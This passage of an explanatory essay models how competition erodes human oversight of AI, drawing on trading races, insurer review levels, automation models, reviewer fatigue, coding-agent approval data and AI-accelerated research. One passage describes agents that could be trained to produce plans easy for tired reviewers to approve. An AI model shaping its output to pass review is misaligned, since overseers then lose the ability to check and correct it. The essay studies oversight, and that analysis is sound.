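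In Gan's model, open publication has the opposite effect. If every company published its capability findings at once, none could get ahead, and each company's research would speed up everyone's progress and add to everyone's danger. All of them would then choose the pace of the common rule. This is consistent with Armstrong and colleagues' result that information makes races more dangerous, because the teams in their model learned how far ahead a rival was without gaining its abilities. The result on publication fails to the extent that companies publish late or keep some research private, and Gan's model leaves out foreign rivals who could use the published findings.

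None of these percentages is an estimate of real risk. The 18 months and the 75% come from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and Gan chose κ so that racing companies would spend 50% on research. The 8.3% follows largely from that choice. With a 25% chance of catastrophe instead, the hurdle falls to 1.7% a month, still about seven times the common rule's. If the takeoff period lasts less than about 13 months, no value of κ produces the assumed race. In the model, companies also choose one research share for the whole period and earn nothing from customers during it. Counting that revenue could lower the cost of restraint, since slower research leaves more computing power for customers, or raise it, if customers leave for better models.

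### When microseconds decide

High-frequency trading, in which computers buy and sell within fractions of a second, is a contest where tiny leads matter and researchers have measured the results. When the price of a stock-index contract changes in Chicago, offers to trade related shares elsewhere briefly stay at the old price. The first firm to accept an outdated offer makes an almost certain profit, while the firm that posted it races to cancel it.

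*The High-Frequency Trading Arms Race* (Budish, Cramton and Shim, 2013) describes a $300 million cable that cut the round trip for messages between New York and Chicago from 16 milliseconds to 13. The money bought only an advantage over slower rivals. As firms became far faster, the duration of the typical trading opportunity in one pair of assets fell from 97 milliseconds in 2005 to 7 in 2011, but its profitability did not change, according to a Richmond Fed summary of the research.

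*Quantifying the high-frequency trading "arms race"* (Aquilina, Budish and O'Neill, 2021) measured such races directly, using 43 days of messages from the London Stock Exchange in 2015, including the failed attempts that ordinary trading records leave out. A typical share in the FTSE 100, an index of the largest British companies, had 537 races a day, which made up about 22% of its trading volume. The winner's most common margin over the first loser was 5 to 10 microseconds (millionths of a second). Six firms won 82% of the races. Each race was worth about £2 on average, but the researchers estimated the worldwide total for shares at about $5 billion a year.

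A person who took one second to approve an order would be at least 100,000 times too slow for that margin, so a firm cannot win these races if a person reviews each trade. In about 4% of races, though, small random delays inside the exchange's computers let a message that had arrived slightly later go first.

Slower investors stayed in the market without joining the race. Aquilina and colleagues estimate that the races cost these investors about 0.005% of the value of their trades, or 50 cents on $10,000. A pension fund can pay that and keep its human managers, but a firm whose whole business is winning the races cannot hold back at all.

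An exchange can change the rules for everyone who trades on it. In the 2015 version of their paper, Budish and colleagues proposed collecting orders and matching them in batches, for example every tenth of a second. A lead of 10 microseconds would then matter only if a batch closed during those 10 microseconds, or about one time in 10,000.

IEX, an American exchange, slows trading more simply, by delaying all incoming and outgoing orders by 350 microseconds. Fortune's *SEC Approves New National Stock Exchange To Rival NYSE, Nasdaq* (2016) reports that US regulators approved the design in June 2016. The exchange stayed small for years but survived. By its own count, IEX handled 2.6% of all US share trading in mid-2025 and 4.3% in the third quarter of 2026. The delay may not explain the growth, since the exchange has also introduced new types of order.

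NYSE American, a smaller exchange in the New York Stock Exchange group, copied the 350-microsecond delay in 2017 and announced in November 2019 that it would drop it. According to NYSE (2019), its market share in the companies listed there had fallen from 12.1% to 11.5%, and the average gap between the best buying and selling prices on the exchange had widened by 40%. These before-and-after figures come from an exchange defending its decision, and they do not separate the effect of the delay from other changes in the market. The exchange also planned to bring back human market makers at the same time. By contrast, *Effects of a Speed Bump on Market Quality and Exchange Competition* (Chakrabarty, Huang and Jain, 2018) found evidence that exchanges with no plans for a speed bump lost market share after one was introduced.

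Slowing down can therefore be commercially viable for an exchange, but IEX is a poor example of unilateral restraint because its delay applies to every trader on the exchange, much like a common rule, and investors may choose the exchange because of it. An insurer that slows its own claims desk to allow human review gets a similar benefit only if customers value that review.

The larger exchanges have a further reason to keep the race going, because they sell the fast data feeds and space for computers that traders need to compete. Budish, Lee and Shim (2024), in *A Theory of Stock Exchange Competition and Innovation*, estimate that the three main American exchange groups earned between $675 million and $790 million from these services in 2015. In their model, the first exchange to eliminate the speed race would win the market from the others, but rivals would soon copy it and compete away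 its profit. All of the exchanges would then lose their income from selling speed. The paper suggests that regulators might not need to impose the change, because protecting the first exchange from imitators for a year or two might be enough to persuade one to try.

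## How much human review firms keep under competition

An insurer can set its oversight level *h* anywhere from 0 (no claims reviewed) to 1 (every claim reviewed), so restraint is usually a matter of degree. Each small cut in review saves staff time and speeds up payment but lets a few more mistakes through. A profit-maximizing insurer keeps cutting until the saving from leaving one more claim unreviewed equals the share of the expected harm that it bears itself. Economists call this kind of balance a *first-order condition*.

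Suppose a review costs $7, as at the claims desk, and the insurer reviews its riskiest claims first. Skipping the review causes no expected harm on the safest claim and $35 on the riskiest, with the harm rising evenly in between. The insurer's choice then depends on who bears the harm and who gains the customers.

| What the insurer takes into account | Skips review if expected harm is below | Oversight level |
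|---|---|---|
| All of the harm | $7 | 80% |
| Half of the harm, because the rest falls on its rival | $14 | 60% |
| Half of the harm, plus $3.50 of profit won from its rival by each faster payment | $21 | 40% |

The two insurers would do best together if each had humans review 80% of its claims, but each would choose 40% on its own. An insurer that reviews half its claims is therefore showing restraint, even though that is far below the best level for both. These percentages don't account for harm to policyholders that costs the insurers nothing.

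### A solved model of layoffs and lost sales

In *The AI Layoff Trap*, Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas (2026) solve a model of job replacement with the same structure. The shared loss is lower demand, because workers replaced by AI have less to spend and every firm in the sector loses sales.

The model has *N* equal firms, each with *L* tasks, and each firm *i* chooses the share α*ᵢ* of its tasks to automate. Three quantities determine the result:

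- *s* is the saving on each automated task, which is the wage minus the cost of the AI.
- *ℓ* is the spending that the sector loses for each automated task. It depends on how much of their wages workers spend in the sector and how much of their lost income they replace.
- *k* sets how quickly the cost of integrating AI rises as a firm moves on to harder tasks.

A firm's profit is

π*ᵢ* = Π₀ + *L*(*s*α*ᵢ* − *ℓ*ᾱ − ½*k*α*ᵢ*²)

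where Π₀ is its profit if nobody automates and ᾱ is the average automation rate across all firms. The firms split the sector's revenue equally, so a firm that automates one more task saves *s* but loses only *ℓ*/*N* in sales. It stops when the rising integration cost has used up the difference, at a rate of (*s* − *ℓ*/*N*)/*k*. Rivals' rates do not appear in this formula, so the same rate is best whatever the others do, which makes it a dominant strategy. If the firms chose a common rate together, they would count the whole loss and stop at (*s* − *ℓ*)/*k*. The gap between the two rates is *ℓ*(1 − 1/*N*)/*k*, as long as both lie between 0 and 1.

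In the paper's illustration, AI costs 30% of the wage, workers spend half their wages in the sector, and they replace 30% of any income they lose. With the wage set at 1, *s* is 0.7 and *ℓ* is 0.35. If *k* is 1, the best common rate is 35%, which adds 6.1% of the original wage bill to each firm's profit, and firms earn less than this if they choose their rates separately.

| Number of firms | Automation rate each firm chooses | Gap | Profit added, as a share of the original wage bill |
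|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 35% | 0 points | 6.1% |
| 2 | 52.5% | 17.5 points | 4.6% |
| 7 | 65% | 30 points | 1.6% |
| Very many | 70% | 35 points | 0% |

More competitors widen the gap because each one bears a smaller share of the loss it causes. A firm with no rivals bears the whole loss, so it automates only as much as is good for the sector's profits.

Under the same formulas, if one of seven firms unilaterally cut its automation to 35% while the others stayed at 65%, its profit would fall by 4.5% of its wage bill. Each of its six rivals would gain 1.5%, or 9% in total. The restrained firm would keep its customers, because AI in the basic model lowers costs without helping a firm win business. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas also consider AI that produces more per task than a worker does. Each firm then automates further to increase its market share. Because all of them do this, their market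 share gains cancel out, and the gap grows.

A remedy can work only if it changes *s*, *k* or the part of *ℓ* that a firm bears. A tax on profits does not reduce over-automation because it takes the same fraction of every dollar however much the firm automates. A universal basic income does not reduce it either, because it adds the same amount to demand whatever firms choose. Retraining and profit-sharing with workers narrow the gap by restoring some of the lost spending. If four of the seven firms agreed to maximise their joint profit, they would cut their automation rate from 65% to 50%, but each would gain by breaking the agreement.

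Of the remedies the paper lists, only a tax on each automated task closes the gap completely. The tax must equal the loss that automating the task causes other firms, *ℓ*(1 − 1/*N*), which is 30% of the wage when there are seven firms. The paper's pessimistic conclusion about agreements depends partly on its model, in which firms choose once and cannot respond to each other later.

### Accidents instead of lost sales

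The algebra carries over if α is the share of actions that nobody reviews and *ℓ* is the expected accident harm per unreviewed action, but some of the conclusions no longer hold.

The result for a monopoly is favourable because a single firm bears the full loss of any sales it destroys. But an insurer with no rivals can still wrong its policyholders or damage a payment network that other industries use. Reducing the number of competitors would not make the insurer take those losses into account, and a tax that covered only the harm to rivals would be too low.

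The number of firms may also matter less, because the firm that causes an accident often bears more than an equal share of the harm. Lost sales across a sector are spread evenly, but the firm that caused the accident can also lose its own customers or have to compensate the victims under a court order. In the claims-desk example, if five insurers split all harm equally, each would bear at most $7 on any claim, so none would have a reason to pay $7 for a review. If each instead paid 60% of the harm it caused, regardless of the number of rivals, it would review 67% of its claims.

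Legal liability can therefore achieve much of what the automation tax would, provided the firm can afford to pay damages. But insurers would still have an incentive to win customers by paying claims faster. An insurer that paid for all the harm but still gained $3.50 for each unreviewed claim would review 70% of claims instead of 80%.

Lost sales also add up linearly, so rivals' choices drop out of the formula. Accidents may not add up this way, and then a firm's best level of human review depends on its rivals' levels. For example, a disaster that destroys the whole market can happen only once. If rivals' agents already have a 50% chance of causing it, half of the risk that a firm adds falls on a market that would be lost anyway, so the firm has half as much reason to avoid adding risk. If agents compound each other's errors, as in the insurers' game of chicken, a firm has more reason to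 review when rivals cut their review, because their cuts make its own more dangerous.

### How cuts spread between rivals

A simple model of this dependence sets each firm's oversight level at *h*₀ + *b* × (its rival's level). The *reaction slope*, *b*, is how many points a firm changes its own level when its rival's level changes by one point. *h*₀ covers everything else that affects the choice, such as wages and the quality of the AI. Two identical firms each settle at a level of *h*₀/(1 − *b*).

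If *h*₀ is 40% and *b* is 0.5, both firms review 80% of their claims. Suppose a rise in reviewers' wages lowers *h*₀ by 5 points at both firms. Each firm first cuts its level to 75%. Seeing its rival at 75%, each then cuts to 72.5%, then to 71.25%, and so on until both reach 70%, for a total cut of 10 points, double the first cut.

| Reaction slope | Total fall after a 5-point cut in *h*₀ |
|---|---|
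| −0.5 | 3.3 points |
| 0 | 5 points |
| 0.5 | 10 points |
| 0.8 | 25 points |
| 0.9 | 50 points |

As the slope *b* approaches 1, even a tiny cut in human review leads both firms to reduce it to zero or the legal minimum. In the basic layoff model the slope is zero, so firms automate too much, but one firm's automation doesn't prompt the other to automate more.

When the slope is positive, one firm's restraint can also spread to its rival. If *b* is 0.5 and only one firm raises its *h*₀ by 5 points, its own level rises by 6.7 points and its rival's by 3.3. The rival follows without any agreement, but not enough to close the difference between them.

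Meng (2026), in *Cognitive Debt*, gives one reason to expect a positive slope. In the model, people choose how much of their thinking to hand over to AI and are penalized if their output falls below the average. When others use more AI, the average rises, so a person who was keeping up must use more too. Hila (2026), in *The Human-AI Delegation-Verification Dilemma*, similarly argues that people who each sensibly skip checking can lock a whole society into lower standards unless institutions set norms for verification. Both arguments are theoretical and concern individuals. Among firms, the slope could be negative if customers who want a human decision move to companies that still offer one.

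Fernández Domingos and Han's online race gives a rough estimate of how strongly players react to a rival. Its odds ratios of 1.3 to 1.8 mean that a player with a 40% chance of switching to Unsafe would have a 46% to 55% chance after a rival's Unsafe move. If that increase of 6 to 15 points is treated as a slope of 0.06 to 0.15, a 5-point cut in human review would grow to less than 6 points as firms reacted to each other. A game with a £2 prize is a poor guide to how firms behave, but the players' reactions were far too weak to cause a spiral.

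### Cuts that rivals do not cause

Firms may also reduce human review without any pressure from competitors, so a falling oversight level does not prove that they are in a race. If better AI halved the harm from every unreviewed claim, an insurer that bore all the harm would rightly lower its oversight level from 80% to 60%. In *Designing Human-AI Collaboration*, Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2025) found that the best policy in their study was to automate the cases where the AI was confident and send the uncertain ones to people. Showing people the AI's prediction in those uncertain cases added almost no benefit.

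Human review can weaken without anyone deciding to cut it. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) points out that a company's capacity for review does not grow just because its agents write more code. If agents quadruple the number of changes and the same engineers check as many as before, the oversight level drops from 100% to 25%. If the engineers instead check everything four times as fast, the official level stays at 100% but each review is less effective.

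Boredom also makes reviewers less careful, and better AI makes this more expensive to prevent. Suppose a careful check takes $2 worth of a reviewer's effort and always finds a mistake if there is one. The insurer can't see effort, so it pays a bonus for each claim that turns out to have been decided correctly. The check improves the reviewer's chance of a bonus only when the AI was wrong. If the AI errs on 10% of claims, the bonus must be at least $20 to justify the effort. At 1% it must be at least $200, and at 0.1% at least $2,000. The insurer would owe this bonus on nearly every claim, since nearly all of them are decided correctly.

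Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon of the Wharton School named this the human-AI contracting paradox in a 2025 working paper. Yin, Su and Li prove a more general version in *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox* (2026). If pay rises linearly with measured accuracy, then as the AI's error rate falls, the cost of sustaining a given level of effort grows at least in proportion to one divided by that rate. More elaborate pay schemes can slow this growth, but the cost still has no upper limit if pay depends only on accuracy. Professional pride and fear of losing their jobs also motivate reviewers in real firms, but dismissal is a weak threat when a missed mistake may take years to appear.

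According to Wharton's *When Better AI Makes Oversight Harder*, a rational firm may respond to this problem by limiting or delaying its use of advanced AI, by relying on the AI entirely and accepting occasional failures, or by choosing a less reliable system that keeps its staff alert. If competition also puts firms that delay at a disadvantage, relying on the AI entirely becomes more attractive.

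Yin and colleagues' solution is to plant errors and pay reviewers for catching them. If 2% of claims contain a planted error and each catch earns $100, a careful check earns the reviewer $2 per claim on average, however rarely the AI itself makes mistakes. The insurer's expected cost also stays at $2 per claim. This works only if reviewers cannot tell planted errors from natural ones.

A firm cannot immediately buy back a skill that its reviewers have lost. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge argued in 1983 that the more an automated industrial system does, the less its operators practise, and the less prepared they are for the rare failure they must handle. In *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) apply this argument to AI agents and add a feedback loop. Tired reviewers approve whatever reads smoothly, and if developers treat those approvals as a sign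 of success, they will train agents to produce plans that are easy to approve.

*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* proposes remedies that include planted errors, enforced breaks, regular work without AI, and asking reviewers to write down their own judgement before seeing the agent's. To the objection that people will adapt to agents as they did to search engines, it argues that a search engine returns results for the user to judge, whereas someone supervising an agent has to follow a long plan as the agent carries it out. It is a position paper that draws on other people's studies, and *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* cautions that nearly all of its evidence on oversight predates agents that work for long periods. The claim that reviewers lose skill is therefore plausible, but the evidence is thinner for agents than for older kinds of automation.

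A long period without accidents can also reduce human review. Meng assumes that people estimate the risk of a crisis from how often they have seen one, and lower their estimate by a fixed proportion after every quiet period. If the estimate falls by 10% each time, a perceived risk of 20% drops to 7% after ten quiet periods. People then rely more on AI and lose more of their own ability, which raises the true risk. An insurer that halves its estimate of the harm will cut its review just as it would if the AI had become twice as safe, and it cannot tell from a clean record whether the AI has become safer or only seems safer.

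These causes can reinforce the competitive pressure to cut human review. When a firm matches a rival's cut, its staff get less practice, which makes their remaining reviews less valuable and the next cut easier to justify. A common rule could remove the pressure from rivals, but it would not keep bored reviewers attentive.

### How often people let agents run

The most detailed figures on everyday review come from developers of coding agents. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of the actions Claude Code, the company's coding agent, asks permission to take. A quarter of interactive sessions start with these permission checks switched off.

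A high approval rate could simply mean that most commands are safe, so the company also ran a test with 1,053 testers hired through a research vendor. It replaced one permission request in each session with a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of the testers refused it. The refusal rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more requests. Fatigue is a natural explanation for the decline, though the testers had less to lose than real users because they were not working on their own projects.

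People review large decisions more closely than small ones. Users reject 39% of the plans that Claude Code presents before starting work, compared with 3% of its individual requests. Some of those rejections must reflect taste more than concern about danger, but the difference still supports Drexler's view that people can keep control of important decisions after they stop checking small ones.

People also tend to require fewer approvals as they gain experience with an agent. The Decoder reports that in an earlier Anthropic study, from February 2026, new users let the agent run without any approvals in about 20% of sessions, while users with about 750 sessions behind them did so in over 40%. The experienced users also interrupted the agent more often (about 9% of the time, compared with 5%), so part of the change was a move from approving each step to watching and stepping in.

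Auto mode replaces the user's approval with an automated check, which blocked 89% of the dangerous commands in the same test. Human reviewers caught 14%, so on these figures the switch reduces both human oversight and the risk of an accident. The filter's advantage would be smaller over reviewers who were alert and had something at stake, and a blind spot in the filter would affect every firm that relied on it. Anthropic also sells the product and benefits when customers use it more.

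In August 2026, Anthropic made auto mode the default for new sessions on most of its individual and team plans. Customers can change the setting, but a supplier's default can lower *h*₀ at many competing firms at once, without any of them reacting to another.

According to the same announcement, business customers who use auto mode submit about 25% more code changes than those who don't, which gives some indication of the autonomy premium. A premium of 22% was enough to trigger defection in one version of the contest between two equal insurers. But busier programmers are probably more likely to choose auto mode, and the number of changes is a crude measure of their value.

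Surveys of companies show more caution. In the trade-press survey reported by Plumb, the share of firms that allow unreviewed software changes, or plan to, fell from 75% to 56%, while the share that expect to keep human approval for the foreseeable future rose from 20% to 42%. In August, only 32% of the firms with autonomous agents already allowed any unreviewed changes, and they limited this to low-risk agents or changes. Another 24% were building towards allowing unreviewed changes.

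The August survey had 140 respondents, about 118 of them at organisations that run autonomous agents. Even a random sample of that size would have a margin of error of about 9 points, and these were readers and panel members who chose to take part. The July and August respondents were different people, and the August group included more senior buyers. The share among senior buyers alone fell from 88% to 61%, so their larger number in August does not explain the overall fall. OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, that July. This may have alarmed managers, but the survey did not establish what caused the fall. Failures at their own organisations also gave respondents reason for caution. Among organisations that test their AI systems before release, 61% said that at least one system had passed its tests and then failed in front of customers within the past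 year.

A larger survey had similar results. Business Standard's *Businesses put up guard rails in deploying AI, prioritise governance* (2026) describes a report on 500 companies by the IT services firm Infosys and HfS Research. Almost 60% said their most advanced agents did simple, rules-based tasks, and only 12% were comfortable giving agents broad access to sensitive data. Infosys has a commercial interest in finding that companies need help with AI projects, because it sells that help.

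The evidence about companies may be consistent with the evidence about individual programmers. A programmer who approves an AI agent's command without reading it may still send the finished code to a colleague for review, so a firm can keep human review at the final step while its staff stop checking the earlier ones.

Most of this caution may be self-interest rather than restraint. The companies in the Infosys survey blamed weak security, poor access to data and unclear accountability, problems that would mostly hurt the companies themselves. A firm that keeps human review because its own agents might embarrass it is maximising its profit, and it is likely to cut review once the agents improve, whether or not its rivals have cut theirs.

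## Whether small advantages compound

An insurer that keeps human review while its rival drops it may lose little in the first year. How much it loses over ten years depends on whether the rival gains advantages faster than the insurer can copy them.

### An equation for a lead

Let *x* be the natural logarithm of the leader's strength divided by its rival's, where strength has the same meaning as in the contest success function. For small leads *x* is close to the percentage lead, so 0.05 means a lead of about 5%. Three rates determine how it changes:

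- *u* is the amount that autonomy adds to the lead each year.
- *f* is the rate of feedback, the fraction by which a lead increases itself each year because being ahead helps a firm get further ahead.
- *v* is the rate of imitation, the fraction of the lead that the rival closes each year.

The lead therefore changes by *u* + (*f* − *v*)*x* a year. If the firms start level, then after *t* years

*x* = *u*(exp((*f* − *v*)*t*) − 1)/(*f* − *v*)

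or simply *ut* if *f* and *v* are equal. The table shows how many times as strong as its rival the leader becomes when *u* is 5%, and its share of the market if *m* = 1.

| | After 1 year | After 5 years | After 10 years | Market share after 10 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation exceeds feedback by 25 points | 1.05 | 1.15 | 1.20 | 55% |
| The two are equal | 1.05 | 1.28 | 1.65 | 62% |
| Feedback exceeds imitation by 25 points | 1.06 | 1.65 | 9.4 | 90% |

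In the top row, the lead levels off near 22%, because at that size the rival's copying erases as much of the lead each year as autonomy and feedback add. In the bottom row, the lead grows about ninefold in ten years and keeps accelerating.

The sign of *f* − *v* matters more than the size of the premium. If autonomy adds only 1% a year but feedback exceeds imitation by 25 points, the leader is 56% ahead after ten years, compared with 44% if autonomy adds 10% a year but imitation exceeds feedback by the same amount. A firm deciding whether to hold back would find the three cases almost identical after one year.

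The sign also determines whether a firm can recover from a temporary pause. Suppose the insurer holds back for one year and then adopts the same agents as its rival, so that *u* drops to zero. Nine years later, the rival's lead is 0.5% if imitation is stronger than feedback, 5% if the two are equal, and 71% if feedback is stronger.

In the equation, autonomy brings a gain every year. If agents instead bring a single improvement, the lead starts at that size and only *f* and *v* change it afterwards. The claims desk example offers one reason to expect a continuing gain, because a ten-minute check slows a firm relatively more each time the AI gets faster. The rates are also unlikely to stay constant for ten years, and no real firm can keep growing faster and faster relative to its rivals.

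### How a lead can feed itself

Extra profit can pay for better agents. Under the contest success function, a firm that is 10% stronger than its rival earns 10% more if *m* is 1, and 61% more if *m* is 5. Suppose both insurers spend the same share of their income on improving their agents, and that doubling this spending makes a firm 20% stronger. At *m* = 1, the leader's extra spending buys an advantage of only 2.5%, about a quarter of its original lead. At *m* = 5, it buys 13%, more than the original 10%, so the lead can grow without any further gain from autonomy. A small premium is therefore most likely to compound in the same decisive markets where it triggers defection.

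AI companies spend much of their income on computing power. Benjamin Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, describes a flywheel in which revenue pays for computing that makes the models worth more to customers. By his figures, OpenAI's revenue has grown three- to fourfold a year and Anthropic's tenfold. But OpenAI's early lead in revenue did not last. Anthropic's annualised revenue reached $65 billion in July 2026, while OpenAI's was a little over $40 billion that summer, according to Financial Times figures quoted by Willison (2026).

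Learning from use is a slow kind of feedback, and an early lead in it can shrink. An insurer whose agents handle real claims learns which garages inflate their estimates and which refusals customers successfully dispute. Suppose each doubling of the claims handled cuts errors by 20%, and one insurer starts a year before another. If both handle 100,000 claims a year, the early starter has twice its rival's experience at the end of the rival's first year and makes 20% fewer errors. Nine years later, it has only 10% more experience and makes 3% fewer errors. The advantage lasts only if it attracts enough customers for the leader to keep handling more claims than its rival.

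Larger firms can spread the fixed cost of a system over more business. A system that costs $10 million a year adds $10 to the cost of each claim at an insurer that handles a million claims a year, but $5 at one that handles two million. In some markets, a product also becomes more valuable to each user as more people use it, which economists call a *network effect*.

The economist W. Brian Arthur showed in *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events* (1989) how a small lead can decide a market permanently. In his model, two kinds of customer arrive in random order and choose between technologies A and B. Suppose one kind prefers A by 10 points, the other prefers B by 10 points, and each earlier user adds one point to the technology they chose. While the two are nearly level, customers choose the one they prefer. Once chance puts A 11 users ahead, every later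 customer chooses A, even those who prefer B. Arthur proved that one technology must eventually capture all new customers under these conditions, and that it may be the worse one. If earlier users make no difference, the two technologies continue to share the market.

An agent platform that links drivers, garages and insurers could tip in this way, because each garage that joins makes it more useful to insurers. An ordinary claims desk probably would not, since a driver gains little from her insurer's other customers. The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, likewise sees the risk of network effects and locked-in customers mainly in AI applications. For the underlying models, it worries more about data, the cost of entry and AI that helps improve itself.

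### AI that speeds up AI research

An AI company can use its product to build the next one. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that in May 2026, the company's model Claude wrote more than 80% of the code added to its main codebase. The typical engineer was adding eight times as much code per day as in 2024. In a poll of 130 research staff that March, the median respondent estimated that AI had roughly quadrupled their output.

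Anthropic calls the eightfold figure "almost certainly an overstatement" of the productivity gain, because lines of code measure quantity, and expects the true gain in March was somewhat below fourfold. In Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren't convinced*, Noah Giansiracusa, a mathematician at Bentley University, argues that more AI-written code shows a helpful technology, not "a great leap". Staff estimates are also weak evidence. METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, had already criticised an earlier Anthropic survey for its small sample and the framing of its questions.

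Anthropic's newer index measures tasks instead of code. Reuters' *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work building its next AI models* (2026) reports that Claude "leads" 26% of the company's AI research and development, meaning it does most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. The share was below 1% in February, and Claude did none of the measured work entirely alone. IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), a Chinese report, says Anthropic drew about 15,000 tasks from its internal records and had Claude models study and rate them. The ratings may therefore miss what Claude tends to miss, and Claude's share of the tasks may differ from its share of the progress.

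How much faster research goes depends on what limits it. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher giving his own opinion, applied several standard economic models to the eightfold rise in code. All of them implied that coding agents had more than doubled the effective output of Anthropic's researchers, if the new code was as good and concise as the old. A reader commented on Kwa's post that making code easier to produce can let people test more ideas while they find good ones about as often as before. In that case, code output could rise eightfold with little effect on results.

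Experiments also need computing time, which faster researchers cannot shorten. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* guesses that people would have to work about five times as fast to double the overall pace of progress. If the same relationship held for smaller differences, a company whose AI made its researchers five times as fast would progress only about 10% faster than one whose AI made them four times as fast.

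The strongest evidence comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), because it examined how quickly the models improved. A small team spent 11 weeks on internal data and interviewed about 15 employees. According to Lorica's summary in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026), Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as before on well-defined tasks. METR tentatively credited AI with 80% of the acceleration and was confident that faster growth in computing power did not explain it. The estimated speedup ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times, depending on how the benchmarks are analysed, and falls to 1.4 when models from other companies are included. Outsiders cannot fully check the conclusions because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative.

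Public data are less clear. Epoch AI, a research organisation, found that progress had sped up since 2023 on three of its four measures of capability. However, it linked the change to reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering, and that improvement in method need not come from AI doing research. Tim Fist and Saif Khan of the Institute for Progress, a think tank, note that Epoch's main index showed no recent speedup as of August 2026. Unreleased models explain part of the disagreement. Mowshowitz (2026) points out in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that public models alone could suggest a single jump, but including internal ones makes a lasting acceleration harder to dismiss.

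When AI speeds up research, a rival can fall further behind in ability while staying the same number of months behind. Suppose a company is four months behind the leader and copies nothing, but has the same resources and uses its own AI for research. It reaches each stage four months after the leader and then gets the same help from AI that the leader had, so it stays four months behind. But if AI has meanwhile doubled the pace of research, those four months contain twice as much progress, and the company's models are twice as far behind in ability. In the equation, *f* is positive as long as the pace keeps rising.

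A developer that pauses for a year while its rivals continue would face the same problem on a larger scale. Anthropic warns that whoever continues "could inherit the lead". Merely keeping people in charge of research may also slow a developer down, because human code review has already become a bottleneck at Anthropic.

### How followers catch up

Research on older industries gives some reason to doubt that early leads last. *First-Mover Advantages* (1988), by the management scholars Marvin Lieberman and David Montgomery, lists ways the first firm in a market can stay ahead. It may own the technology, buy up scarce assets, or win customers who find it costly to switch. But later firms can copy at lower cost, avoid the pioneer's mistakes, and exploit changes that the pioneer is slow to respond to. In 1998, Lieberman and Montgomery tied the value of moving first more closely to a firm's own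 skills and resources. This makes it difficult to compare pioneers with later firms, since a pioneer may succeed because it was a better firm to begin with.

Peter Golder and Gerard Tellis tested the idea in *Pioneer Advantage: Marketing Logic or Marketing Legend?* (1993). Earlier studies had found that pioneers kept large market shares, but many of those studies left out failed firms and relied on survivors' accounts of who came first. Golder and Tellis used historical records to trace about 500 brands in 50 product categories. Almost half of the pioneers had failed, and the average pioneer's market share was about 10%. Firms that led their markets early in the growth phase did much better, though they had entered an average of 13 years after the pioneers. This is good evidence that being first is not enough to secure a lasting lead. It is weaker evidence about a firm that is first to use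 agents in an existing market. An industry whose products last decades may also differ from one whose best model changes within months.

AI companies copy each other quickly. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) describes how a small team of academics came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's system for predicting protein structures, within seven months of its release. After OpenAI introduced its first reasoning model, several competitors released their own within months, some using several times less computing power.

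Companies can also train a model on a stronger one's answers, which is often called *distillation*. The Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 scored 72% on a test of advanced science questions. A distilled version with well under half as many active parameters (the internal values it uses for each step) scored 59%, and a much smaller one scored 34%. Epoch AI guesses that distillation can cut the computing power a follower needs several-fold, but not by enough to make up for the tenfold difference that many Chinese companies face.

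Employees also carry knowledge between companies, both to and from the leader. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI and Anthropic pay junior researchers about twice as much as DeepSeek does, after adjusting for living costs. Staff movement may therefore help the leader, which can hire the people who made its rivals' discoveries.

Epoch AI measures the remaining gaps with its Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. In spring 2026, the best models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic scored within about 3 points of each other. Between November 2025 and March 2026, the highest score had passed from Google to OpenAI, back to Google and then to OpenAI again. Each margin was smaller than the uncertainty in the scores, so these changes are better evidence that the contest is close than that any one company is ahead.

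The gap is larger for *open-weight* models, which anyone can download and run. Epoch AI put it at three months in October 2025 and four months in May 2026. In cybersecurity, Semafor's *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* (2026) reports a British government estimate of four to seven months. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists a later one of six to seven months.

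| What the researchers compared | Date | How far open models were behind |
|---|---|---|
| General capability, Epoch AI | October 2025 | 3 months, or 7 points |
| General capability, Epoch AI | May 2026 | 4 months, or 8 points |
| Cybersecurity, British government | August 2026 | 4 to 7 months |
| Cybersecurity, Epoch AI | October 2026 | 6 to 7 months |

When imitation outpaces feedback, the equation gives roughly this pattern, in which the gap stays at a few months while all the models improve. The leaders keep adding something new, and the followers copy enough to keep the lead from growing much. The small increase in 2026 could be an early effect of AI-assisted research, but a one-point change is too small to tell.

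The average also hides large swings. SemiAnalysis, a technology research firm, describes cycles in which one company finds a new method and pulls ahead until the others identify and copy it. Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* (2026) gives an example. In May 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, put China six to twelve months behind in the most dangerous cyber skills. Ten weeks later, the Chinese company Moonshot released a model that rivalled the best from Anthropic and OpenAI on key benchmarks, though those benchmarks may not have measured the same cyber skills.

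Secrecy could slow this catching up. A competitor cannot train on the answers of a model it cannot use, and Fist and Khan note that companies appear to use their best models internally for weeks to months before releasing them. If AI speeds up research during that time, the lead inside the laboratories may be larger than comparisons of public models show. Epoch AI expects that companies with more computing power will be able to run more of the best AI researchers, which could widen the gap even if the ratio of computing power stays the same. In April 2026, several months before METR's assessment, Epoch AI judged these gains "maybe noticeable but not game-changing".

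### Capability, profit and firms that only buy AI

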